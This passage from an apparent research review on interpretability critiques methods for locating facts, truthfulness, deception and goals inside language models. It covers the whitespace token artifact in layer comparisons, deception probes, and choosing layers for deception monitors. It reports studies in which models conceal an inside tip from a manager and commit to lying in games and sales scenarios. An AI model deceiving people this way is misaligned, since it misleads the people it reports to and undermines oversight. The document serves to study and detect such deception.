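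| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |

These case studies are not a statistical test. Benz and colleagues say that the results tend to fall in a similar region of the network, but that tracing may be unsuitable for identifying a single layer. A shift of eight layers, a sixth of the network's depth, is large enough to change which layer someone would choose to edit.

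The model could produce this result without storing the fact in three places. If the curve has a broad plateau, small differences can move its peak by several layers. Wording could also change the depth at which attention transfers information to the end of the prompt, which would move the peak even if the lookup stayed at the same layer. Tracing each prompt repeatedly with fresh noise would show how much the peak moves when the wording stays the same.

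### More than one causal site

A site can have a large, repeatable causal effect without being the only one that does. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed memory from token to token instead of using attention over earlier text. They identified heads that respond strongly to the token marking the start of a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, these were about 5% of all heads, and ablating them greatly worsened predictions for the next few tokens.

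They then ablated a different set of heads, chosen only for high activation at the start token. It shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first set, but ablating it did at least as much damage. A researcher who had tested only one set could have mistaken it for the mechanism's sole location. Both sets could be necessary parts of the same computation, so the results don't conflict.

The size of the effect also depended on the type of intervention. Changing the signal that Jiang and Zhang had used to identify the heads raised the model's loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the same heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3.

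Jiang and Zhang's study used ablation and did not concern facts. They did not find a similar pattern of multiple sets in the Pythia transformers they tested for comparison. The study is therefore weak evidence about where transformers store facts, but it illustrates why researchers should test alternative sites of the same size before calling one *the* location.

### Replies in defense of tracing

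Defenders can point out that the original claim was about a range of layers. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact, and that the order of those layers matters little. That is compatible with successful edits at many middle layers and with traced layers between 12 and 20. But the conjecture does not cover the first or 25th of GPT-J's 28 layers, where edits also worked.

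Defenders of causal tracing can also argue that a good edit has to do more than change one answer. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that edits carried over best to rephrased prompts at layer 18, close to the tracing peaks at layers 15 and 17. But this agreement is between averages, and Hase and colleagues found no useful relation between tracing results and edit success for individual facts. Tracing and editing may also both peak in the middle layers because by then the model has assembled the subject's name but has not yet moved the information to the end of the prompt. The peaks would then coincide wherever the facts were stored.

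Tracing has been better at identifying which token and which kind of component to edit. Hase and colleagues say it helped reveal the role of early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Edits at that token work better on average than edits elsewhere. When Meng and colleagues edited late attention, the model mostly repeated the new answer without generalizing it. But the comparison between tokens also relies on averages, and Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact test, like the one they ran for layers, would provide stronger evidence.

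## Comparing layers across datasets

Researchers often test which layers a task depends on by disturbing or removing some layers and measuring how much the model's performance drops on two corpora (collections of text), such as math solutions and encyclopedia articles. They infer that early layers specialize in a task if disturbing those layers lowers performance more on that task's corpus. This inference can be wrong because the corpora usually also differ in the tokens the model must predict and in how researchers score its answers, and either difference can look like specialization.

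In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing the most critical layers cut accuracy on math problems by 60–80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, were 10–30%. They conclude that math depends on specialized layers and factual recall does not. But math solutions are usually much longer than factual answers, and one mistake can ruin them. If removing a layer caused a fatal error at 1% of tokens, a 100-token solution would fail 63% of the time and a three-token answer only 3%. The difference in length wouldn't explain why layer 23 of Qwen mattered more than its neighbors, but it could make that gap between layers much larger on math.

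The scoring method can also change which layers seem important. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from two models and tested them on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities of the answer choices, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write their answers to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in score.

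Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. However, they scored the main knowledge and retrieval tests by probabilities and the main reasoning test by written answers. MathQA, a math test they scored as multiple choice, is the fairer comparison. The damage on MathQA extended into the middle layers, but even the largest early-layer drops were only 6–8 percentage points.

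*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) has a stronger design because it measures both abilities after disabling each set of components. Disabling "recall" components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling "reasoning" components lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%. A general difference in difficulty can't explain both results, but a difference in vocabulary or format could. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that reasoning and recall texts were already almost perfectly separable at layer 1, plausibly because of such a difference in vocabulary or format.

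The kind of word a model predicts can shift a depth profile by many layers. Gupta and colleagues found with the tuned lens that determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while content words did so closer to layer 20. In a corpus containing only these two kinds of word, the average would be layer 12.5 if half the words were determiners and layer 17 if a fifth were, even if the model treated each word identically in both cases.

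### A difference of differences

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, measured how much token types affect such comparisons. They used solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Wikipedia articles from a corpus called Wikitext. They defined damage, D, as the intact model's accuracy minus its accuracy with a group of layers disturbed, and calculated

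interaction = [D_early(GSM8K) − D_early(Wikitext)] − [D_late(GSM8K) − D_late(Wikitext)]

The interaction is positive if GSM8K's extra damage is greater when the early layers are disturbed than when the late ones are. Both subtractions, between corpora and between depths, are necessary because one corpus may be more fragile at every depth, and early layers may matter more for every corpus. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) reports that bypassing early layers generally did the most harm in transformers of up to 14 billion parameters.

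Li and colleagues disturbed either the first or the last third of the layers by replacing each layer's output h with 0.8h + 0.2m, where m is the average output at that layer and position across the corpus. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, these thirds were layers 0–8 and 18–27. They checked whether the model's top prediction for the next token matched the token three places ahead. This test is unusual because the model isn't trained to make that match.

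In Qwen2.5-7B, the interaction was +0.025, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.029. It was positive in all five models tested. From these results alone, someone could conclude that early layers specialize in math.

### How whitespace determines the sign

Li and colleagues then sorted the target tokens, which are used to score the predictions, into five types and calculated the interaction for each. Whitespace made up 8.1% of the targets in GSM8K but only 2.5% in Wikitext. In "The answer is 9", for example, the space before the number is a separate token. The table shows each type's interaction in Qwen2.5-7B multiplied by that type's share of GSM8K targets.

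| Target type | Share of GSM8K | Interaction | Share × interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 8.1% | +0.518 | +0.042 |
| Content words | 37.4% | −0.008 | −0.003 |
| Numbers | 22.5% | −0.018 | −0.004 |
| Punctuation | 8.6% | −0.098 | −0.008 |
| Function words | 23.4% | −0.026 | −0.006 |

The last column adds up to +0.021. Whitespace makes the total positive even though it accounts for only 8% of the targets. Without whitespace, the interaction is −0.025. With Wikitext's proportions, the same five interactions add up to −0.012. The total becomes positive when whitespace reaches roughly 4–5% of the targets.

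The pooled figure is +0.025 rather than +0.021 because using each corpus's own proportions adds about 0.006 and averaging accuracy within each text first subtracts about 0.001. The difference in proportions therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect in Qwen, and it reduces the pooled figure in the other two models analyzed this way. Most of the effect comes from the large whitespace interaction, which would remain if both corpora had GSM8K's proportions.

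Results from MATH, a set of competition problems, support this reading. Its whitespace share is less than one percentage point above Wikitext's, but its whitespace interaction was +0.43 to +0.64. A pooled comparison can therefore be misleading even when datasets have similar proportions of whitespace.

### Why damage raised accuracy

The whitespace interaction is positive because disturbing late layers raised whitespace accuracy on GSM8K. A rise in accuracy counts as negative damage, and subtracting it makes the interaction positive. The three models analyzed by type matched about 2% of whitespace targets on GSM8K when intact and 79–95% when disturbed. On Wikitext, whitespace accuracy changed by at most 16 percentage points. The early layers' contribution to the interaction was negative in all three models.

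The disturbed models predicted a lone space at 70–91% of all GSM8K positions, almost regardless of the target. Since a space was also the most common target, many of these predictions happened to match, even though the models had not become better at recognizing where spaces belong. On Wikitext, the most common prediction was a comma or "and". Blending toward a corpus's average state probably pushes the model toward a default output typical of that corpus, which would explain the difference.

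This also weakens the opposite conclusion, that late layers specialize in math, which is based on the interaction being negative without whitespace. A model that predicts a space at most positions will get most other tokens wrong, whatever its late layers normally do.

The effect depends on how strongly the states are blended. In Qwen, the whitespace interaction was indistinguishable from zero at 5% blending, then rose to +0.05 at 10%, +0.52 at 20% and +0.90 at 40%. The interaction measured directly on all other tokens was not reliably positive in any model at any of the five strengths tested.

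### Matching the token mixture

To compare corpora with the same proportions of token types, Li and colleagues calculate

M(q) = Σ q(type) × interaction(type)

where q is one set of proportions applied to both corpora. This is the mixture-matched summary. The result depends on which proportions a researcher chooses.

| Model | Pooled | Whitespace excluded | GSM8K proportions | Wikitext proportions |
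|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | −0.025 | +0.021 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | −0.033 | +0.051 | −0.012 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.042 | −0.013 | +0.045 | +0.007 |

Neither corpus has the right mix of token types for a general claim about layers. When the interactions for different types have opposite signs, reporting each type separately is more informative than choosing one total. Excluding whitespace is reasonable for prose, but in code the model may have to get newlines and indentation right.

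Matching token types doesn't remove differences in difficulty. In another experiment, Li and colleagues blended each state with one from a different text in the same corpus and scored ordinary next-token predictions. The interaction for content words was small but positive in all five models tested. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on content words in one run.

| Condition | GSM8K | Wikitext |
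|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.7% | 39.0% |
| Early layers disturbed | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Late layers disturbed | 7.4% | 4.8% |

Disturbing early layers reduced accuracy by 2.4 points more than disturbing late ones on GSM8K and by 1.3 points more on Wikitext, an interaction of about +0.011. But the model's intact accuracy was much higher on GSM8K. As a share of intact accuracy, the extra early damage was 2.7% on GSM8K and 3.3% on Wikitext, so the early layers no longer appear specialized for math.

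To correct for this, Li and colleagues separated the tokens the intact model predicted correctly from the rest, then gave the two groups the same weights in both corpora. The content-word interactions fell to between −0.003 and +0.003, and none was distinguishable from zero. Interactions of almost +0.03 remained for numbers in Llama and Gemma. These are more likely to reflect a real difference between layers, although the corpora may still differ in other ways.

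### Screening corpora before running a model

Li and colleagues also propose a screen that needs only the models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. It rates a pair of corpora as high risk if the corpus under study has at least 4.5 percentage points more whitespace and at least 0.5 fewer characters per token, and the overall difference in token types reaches a set minimum. A pair is low risk if the two corpora differ by at most 2 points in whitespace share and 0.35 in characters per token. Some pairs fall in between, and the screen treats source code separately because of its structural whitespace.

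The researchers fixed the labels for new pairs of corpora before disturbing any layers. They predicted a large effect concentrated on whitespace for high-risk pairs and a small one for low-risk pairs. All 15 predictions, for five pairs in three models each, were correct. However, both high-risk pairs included GSM8K and none of the low-risk pairs did, so checking for GSM8K would have worked equally well. The researchers had also seen the calibration results when they set the thresholds for success, and they call the test exploratory.

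The sign reversals occur across a wider range of data. In the high- and medium-risk pairs, including ones with MATH and the reading test DROP, all 14 positive pooled results became negative when whitespace was excluded. In the other pairs, only 2 of 10 did. Using the comparison corpus's proportions instead of excluding whitespace reversed 11 of the 14.

The evidence comes mainly from only one pair of corpora and one family of disturbances, and the main pooled effects are only 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points. When the study kept the same blending toward the average but used ordinary next-token scoring, the whitespace interaction was negative in Qwen and positive in Llama and Gemma. The study shows that one token type can produce a depth pattern that repeats across models. It did not reanalyze published claims such as those of Nepal and colleagues, so it doesn't show how many have this problem.

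### Replication with the same data

Repeating an experiment in more models reduces the risk that the result is peculiar to one network, but it does not remove a bias in the data they share. All five models in the main comparison processed the same math solutions and Wikipedia articles, and their tokenizers all produced more lone spaces for the math than for the articles. Agreement between the models was therefore weak evidence for early-layer specialization.

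Epidemiologists have a similar problem when several studies share a source of error. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) recommends combining approaches whose main biases are unrelated. *Triangulation in biomedical research* (Wolters, 2025) warns that different methods can agree because of a bias in the data. For the same reason, switching from ablation to patching may not help if researchers keep the same two corpora.

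A better test keeps the task the same and changes the data. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy token sequences and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated search found different circuits (sets of connections that perform a task) for common and rare tokens. But circuits found with one group of tokens generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups' circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

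Repeated searches with equally common tokens also found different circuits, so some of the apparent specialization was noise from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues applied them to small models that used separate components for two rules, and the tests distinguished those circuits.

Researchers could test the claim about math in a similar way by reformatting the GSM8K solutions so that no space is a separate token. If the early-layer effect disappeared, the formatting would be the cause, since the problems and reasoning would be unchanged.

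## Truthfulness, deception and goals

Researchers studying a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower can check whether each answer is true. To locate deception, they also have to establish that the model had the correct information and gave a false answer to mislead someone. Goals are similarly hard to label because the same behavior can serve many of them.

The comparisons are also less well matched. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum changes one name in a prompt, but honest and deceptive examples usually differ in their instructions, and often in topic and difficulty too. If a model's activations for the two groups separate at some layer, any of these differences could be responsible.

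### Contestable labels

A label can refer to something that did not exist when the researchers recorded the activations. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt had assigned a secret option instead, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

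In the first version, every run had the same text up to the later question, and therefore the same activations, so no layer could contain a choice that differed between runs. A probe trained to predict the model's later answer from the activations at "DONE" would have to separate identical vectors.

Random sampling can also produce a false answer that the model ranked below the true one. In a test with factual records, Shkolnikov found that about one in five sampled answers was false when the sampling settings allowed a false answer. A dataset that labels every false answer as deceptive would include these answers.

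Changing only what the recipient knows gives a better label. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the model played a trading system that had acted on an inside tip and was reporting to a manager. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the manager did not know about it. This is evidence that the chance to mislead someone affected the answer. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positive wording, and 8 and 1 with negative wording. A probe trained on this contrast would still need testing on both wordings.

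### Truthfulness heads and random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a few attention heads encode truthfulness. They first replicated an earlier method, inference-time intervention, on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers). The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

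They trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head, they took the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. They scaled this direction by how much the head's output normally varies along it, and added the result to the head's output while the model generated text. Other models then scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main measure was the product of the two scores, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

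As a control, Wang and Veitch repeated the intervention on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random sets often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

However, the same activations determined both which heads to edit and what to add to them. At a head where the probe performs badly, the measured difference between true and false answers may be mostly noise. Adding it would then do little, even if a better edit at the same head could make the model truthful. The control therefore compared a good edit at the selected heads with what may have been poor edits at the random ones.

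For a fairer comparison, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at each location. They trained the edits to make true answers more probable relative to false ones, up to a limit. At each layer, the edit has the form

change to the residual stream = (a · o) × Σ W_h b_h

Here o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and W_h is the matrix that writes head h's output to the residual stream. The trained parameters are the vector a, which sets the edit's strength for each input, and the vectors b_h, which set its direction. The sum includes only the heads under test.

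Similar training without restrictions on heads gave answers that were almost always both truthful and informative. Edits restricted to the 16 selected heads did about as well, and edits at the random heads often did too, including at sets that had shown little effect in the first control.

They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as training across all the heads, and none of the five had high probing accuracy. If the sample is representative, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work this well.

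These results show that a successful edit at one location does not establish that the network normally does the relevant computation there. They also show that random locations are a weak control if the edit is worse there. A simple explanation is that later layers respond to certain directions in the residual stream, and many heads can write to those directions when edited, even if they normally don't.

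The probing results still hold, since true and false answers remain easiest to distinguish at the selected heads. Those heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Location still matters for editing, because 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full training. The experiment did not test whether the unedited model needs the selected heads, so truthfulness could still depend on a small set of components. Wang and Veitch's suggestion that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable is therefore stronger than their evidence supports.

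The edits were also less local than they seem. The restriction applied to the b vectors but not to a, so the strength of an edit at one head could depend on the outputs of every head in its layer. An edit at a random head may therefore have depended on information about truthfulness from other heads in the layer. A constant strength, which Wang and Veitch mention as an alternative, would rule this out.

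### Variation among deception probes

Training data can matter much more than depth. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Each pair of training examples gave the model the same factual statement as its own response, but one system prompt told it to be honest and the other to be deceptive. They excluded the last five tokens so that the probe could not use whether the statement turned out to be true.

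The study varied the system prompts, factual statements, tokens used and layer, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. It repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The figures for layers are hard to generalize because the Gemma probes covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42. All three may lie on the plateau common in probing curves. If three layers had average scores of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, and the only other variation came from prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the layer would explain less than 1% of the variance. Adding one early layer with an average score of 0.50 would raise that share to about 43%.

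The prompts varied more widely, covering deception from white lies to forgery. The full collection also included pairs about non-deceptive behavior. If the analysis included those pairs, they probably increased the prompts' share.

Averaging scores across kinds of deception can also hide that different kinds are easiest to read at different layers. If layer 20 scored 0.9 on bluffing and 0.6 on concealment, and layer 31 did the reverse, both would average 0.75 and the choice of layer would appear not to matter. Natarajan and colleagues used only layer 20 in their later experiments, so those experiments don't show whether the best layer depends on the kind of deception.

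A probe's score at one layer can depend heavily on the test. With the standard honest and deceptive prompts, the layer 20 probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood. The same probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, on questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it knows. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Layer 20 therefore contains information that distinguishes honest from deceptive examples in nearly every dataset, but some of that information could be about topic or format.

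### Deception at layer 11

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports, on much weaker evidence, that deceptive behavior appears in relatively early layers, citing layer 11 of Gemma-2-9B.

Their test gives a model a list of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. In the version they used to study activations, one link is missing, so the answer is no. They then ask about a shorter part of the chain with the same missing link. If the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, they count this as deceptive behavior, reasoning that the easier question reveals what the model believed.

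Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this score can't distinguish deception from a lack of ability, so they combine it with a second score, which measures whether the model's errors favor one conclusion, such as that a path exists. But a model that assumes a path exists whenever it loses track of a long chain would score high on both. Shkolnikov likewise argues that ordinary limits on ability could explain the lopsided errors, and that an answer to a later, easier question does not establish what the model believed earlier.

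The evidence about depth consists of plots of Gemma's activations at two layers, labeled 11 and 43. The plots use principal component analysis, which projects the activations onto the few directions where they vary most. Red dots mark questions where the model's two answers conflicted. Wu and colleagues infer an early onset from the many red dots already present at layer 11. But the colors come from the model's answers, so a plot of any layer would contain the same number of red dots, even if that layer's activations were random.

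The positions of the dots are more informative. As the chains get longer, there are more red dots, and they gather in one cluster. However, longer chains also make the prompts longer and the questions harder, and either change can shift the activations. Even among chains of equal length, a cluster could reflect the wording, which the researchers varied, or the model's tendency to answer "yes". The researchers also report that inconsistent answers do not cluster this way in Llama-3.1-8B. That plot is also labeled layer 43, but the model has only 32 layers, so it is unclear which layer the plot shows.

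Evidence for the claim about layer 11 would need to include:

- a label that separates deception from error, such as a change in the answer when only the recipient's knowledge changes
- a comparison between deceptive answers and honest mistakes, using chains of the same length, the same wording and the same wrong answer
- a classifier tested on new questions at every layer, to show where the two groups begin to separate
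- an intervention near layer 11 that changes deceptive answers more than honest mistakes, and does so better than equally well-optimized interventions at other depths

### Attention heads for deceptive commitment

*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, May 2026) presents better-controlled evidence for a set of deception heads. Merrill and Srivastava tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before acting, in five situations that reward deception without asking for it, including a card game called Bluff and the sale of a used car with hidden defects.

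To find where a model becomes committed to deceiving, the researchers cut its reasoning off after a given sentence and sampled 50 continuations. A sentence counted as a deceptive commitment if including it raised the share of deceptive outcomes by more than 30 percentage points. The labels came from the game rules, so they are consistent but not always accurate. In a maze game, for example, advice that did not follow a shortest path counted as deceptive even if it was a mistake.

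They then used attribution patching to rank the attention heads, replacing each head's activations during the deceptive sentence with activations from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. For each model, they chose the smallest set of heads that at least halved the deceptive sentence's average token probability on validation examples from Bluff. The table shows the percentage reductions on new examples from the same game.

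| Model | Heads selected | Honest activations, selected heads | Unrelated deceptive activations, selected heads | Honest activations, random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 57.6 | 32.5 | 12.4 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 53.2 | 34.3 | 9.1 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 45.5 | 34.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 75.4 | 67.1 | 25.2 |

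The last column is a good control for depth. It keeps the number of heads in each layer the same, so differences in sensitivity between layers can't explain why the selected heads had a larger effect. The selected heads also reduced the sentence's probability by 31–77% on average in the other situations, although the researchers chose them using only Bluff.

It is less clear that these heads carry information specifically about deception. Replacing their activations with an average from ten unrelated deceptive sentences also had a large effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, this effect was nearly as large as that of using honest activations. In the situations other than Bluff, even pushing that model's heads in a deceptive direction lowered the deceptive sentence's probability by 50.6%. The other three models responded much less to that push.

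Merrill and Srivastava attribute much of the effect of unrelated activations to their measure, which tracks the probability of one exact sentence. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each becomes half as likely, the whole sentence becomes about a million times less likely. The model could still tell the same lie in other words. An honest continuation also differs from the deceptive one in wording, so patching in its activations could make the deceptive sentence less likely without affecting any commitment to deceive. Patching in activations from a different deceptive sentence at the same point in the reasoning would test this. If that lowered the probability as much as the honest sentence did, the heads would be better described as carrying information about wording than a commitment to deceive.

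A separate experiment measured deception itself. In R1-Distill Qwen-7B, the researchers steered the selected heads in an honest direction for the first 50 tokens after the cutoff. The share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. This evidence is more relevant, but it covers one model and ten starting points per situation. Given Wang and Veitch's results, the experiment would also need a comparison with optimized steering at other heads.

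### Seven searches for the effect of a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) set a stricter standard and found no compact site. The study examined how a misleading hint from an authority changes a model's answers. Li, Ma and colleagues told the model that a Stanford professor endorsed a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the hint but gave the professor's answer with it.

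Their main model was the same R1-Distill Qwen-14B in which Merrill and Srivastava identified 64 heads. In seven tests, they copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it and measured how much of the correct answer's lead over the hinted answer returned. A site had to restore more of this lead in cases where the hint had changed the answer than in similar cases where it had not.

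The changed cases recovered more than the others in only one test, a scan of six layers and the last 24 token positions. The scan selected the best of many sites and reported its result on the same examples, so the difference could have arisen by chance. The changed cases did not recover more when the researchers patched the sites that the scan had selected, or when they tested selected sites on held-out cases.

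Li and colleagues conclude that their methods did not isolate a compact mechanism, which does not prove that none exists. The way they scored recovery supports this caution, because it can produce a negative result even at a site that matters. Suppose the hint lowers the correct answer's lead from 4 to −4 in a case where the model's answer changes, and from 4 to 3 in a case where it doesn't. A patch that adds 2 to the lead in both cases recovers a quarter of the loss in the first and twice the loss in the second. The researchers capped scores at 1, so the patch scores 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second, although it had the same effect on both.

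The two studies don't contradict each other. They examined different behaviors. Merrill and Srivastava also patched many heads throughout a sentence and didn't require a larger effect on deceptive sentences than on honest ones. In an initial analysis by Li and colleagues, patching restored at least half of the lost lead in 11 of the 48 changed cases and also beat random layers and directions. By that weaker standard, Li and colleagues could have reported causal sites too.

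### Goals in language-model agents

Early studies of goals often used small networks trained to solve mazes, where the target has a position researchers can look for in the activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a similar task. The model saw a grid written as text and moved toward a goal square one step at a time. Nonlinear probes recovered a rough map from its activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

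Since the prompt already shows where the goal is, the probes may only be detecting how the model represents the input. Decoding a position from the model's activations also doesn't show that the model is trying to reach it. In one version, the grid contained a useless key, and the agent still collected it in 17% of runs. To distinguish a goal from a landmark, researchers would have to show that the goal's representation controls the agent's moves in a way that the representations of other objects do not.

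Arghal and colleagues also found that activations from before the model's reasoning preserved more of the map and longer plans, while activations from after it related more to the next move. The best layer for probing a goal before reasoning may therefore not be the best layer afterward.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) make a more specific claim about location. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model, programming tasks with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting certain words. They identified 122 "goal heads" in layers 28–55 that carry information about the next step.

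To find these heads, the researchers used two prompts that asked for different checks in different programming languages. They searched for a small set of heads whose outputs, when copied from the first prompt to the second, made the model start the first check in the second language. Because the code for a check differs between languages, this method favors heads that carry the operation over heads that carry particular words. The copied outputs made the model perform the intended step about 87% of the time on average, as judged by a language model that also gave credit for partial matches.

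Two further experiments tested whether the model depends on these heads. In the first, the researchers blocked all other heads from layer 20 onward, about 93% of the heads in those layers, from reading the part of the prompt that described the next step. The model could still usually perform the step. In the second, they blocked only the 122 goal heads, and performance again stayed largely intact. It fell sharply only when they blocked a broader set of 250 heads.

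The 122 heads are therefore sufficient to carry the information under these conditions, but not necessary. Other heads can also carry it, as in the Mamba-2 study, where two largely separate sets of heads both had strong effects. The 122 heads may not be sufficient on their own, because layers 0–19 and all the MLPs were still working normally and may already have processed the instructions.

The range of layers 28–55 also partly reflects the search, which changed heads only at the last token and rewarded a change in the next one. It would miss heads that process the goal earlier in the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly reads the goal from the prompt and compares it with the code written so far, rather than storing the goal and carrying it forward from token to token. They could redirect the model partway through a step by changing what the goal heads read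 from the task description, which supports this proposal. On this account, the model retrieves the goal in layers 28–55, but the lasting record of it is the text of the prompt.

### Choosing a layer for a deception monitor

A monitor only needs a signal that predicts deception in new situations, so the choice of layer should depend on tests of that prediction. The best layer for steering is not a reliable guide to the best layer for monitoring, as the emotion experiments in omni-modal models showed. Similarly, Wang and Veitch found five single heads where intervention was effective, but none had high probing accuracy.

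They also argue that one can't monitor truthfulness by probing a few heads, because changes elsewhere in the model can alter its behavior. This is a serious concern if someone edits or retrains the model after building the monitor. In an unchanged model, a signal that doesn't cause the behavior can still be useful, as long as it continues to predict that behavior.

For a model like Gemma-2-9B, a layer near the middle is a reasonable starting point, and choosing suitable training prompts is likely to help more than moving a few layers. Natarajan and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721 by choosing one prompt pair on validation data. Choosing the best pair for each kind of deception gave 0.797, but they chose those pairs using the test results, so that figure is optimistic. Developers should first decide which kinds of deception they need to detect, then compare layers separately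 for each.

Researchers should also test a deception monitor on situations absent from its training data. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four situations and tested them on a fifth. Classifiers that used final-layer activations predicted deceptive commitments with an AUROC of 0.645–0.714. Classifiers that used only the words were near chance, so the activations added information, but the activation scores are far below the near-perfect ones that Natarajan and colleagues obtained by training and testing on the same dataset. Merrill and Srivastava tested only the final layer, so an earlier layer might transfer better.

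## Controls that separate location from sensitivity

Before measuring, researchers should write down which of the four meanings of "where" they are testing: where information can be read, what writes it, which states the output depends on, or where an edit works. This stops them from testing one meaning and reporting another, and it determines which controls they need, though it doesn't rule out any artifact.

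*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposes a standard that pairs each kind of evidence with its own control. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had endorsed a wrong option, and then explained their answers. In the three main models, the expert's opinion raised the rate at which they chose that option by 64–68 percentage points, so it was a known partial cause of their answers. The study tested whether the models used the opinion again when explaining their answers.

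A claim about location also depends on the comparison prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence about Mary and John in *MIB*, a benchmark of localization methods. If researchers replace one name with a random one, they test how the model prefers the correct name to a random name rather than how it prefers Mary to John.

### The sensitivity profile

To measure a sensitivity profile, researchers repeat the experiment at each layer, but add random vectors to the residual stream instead of the vector under test. They use vectors of the same length, add them at the same tokens, and measure the same output score. They then plot the root-mean-square change in the score over many random vectors and prompts. A signed average would mostly cancel out, because random vectors raise the score about as often as they lower it.

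If random directions produce the same peak as the vector under test, the peak is not evidence about that vector. If they don't, the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the peak. But later layers might amplify a family of directions, including the one under test, more than they amplify random ones.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) provides the strongest recent example of this control. The researchers showed a model ten labeled tokens, added a concept vector to the residual stream at one of them, and asked which position they had changed, with "none" as an allowed answer. They then repeated the test with random vectors of the same norm. The table shows percentages of trials.

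| Model | Concept vector: correct position | Random direction: correct position | Random direction: any position | No change: any position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.34 | 0.84 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.63 | 6.71 | 24.90 | 30.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.16 | 0.00 | 4.59 | 6.67 |

The models could not reliably name the position even though the added vectors were three to six times as long as the residual stream at that token. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was added, not merely to the fact that something was added.

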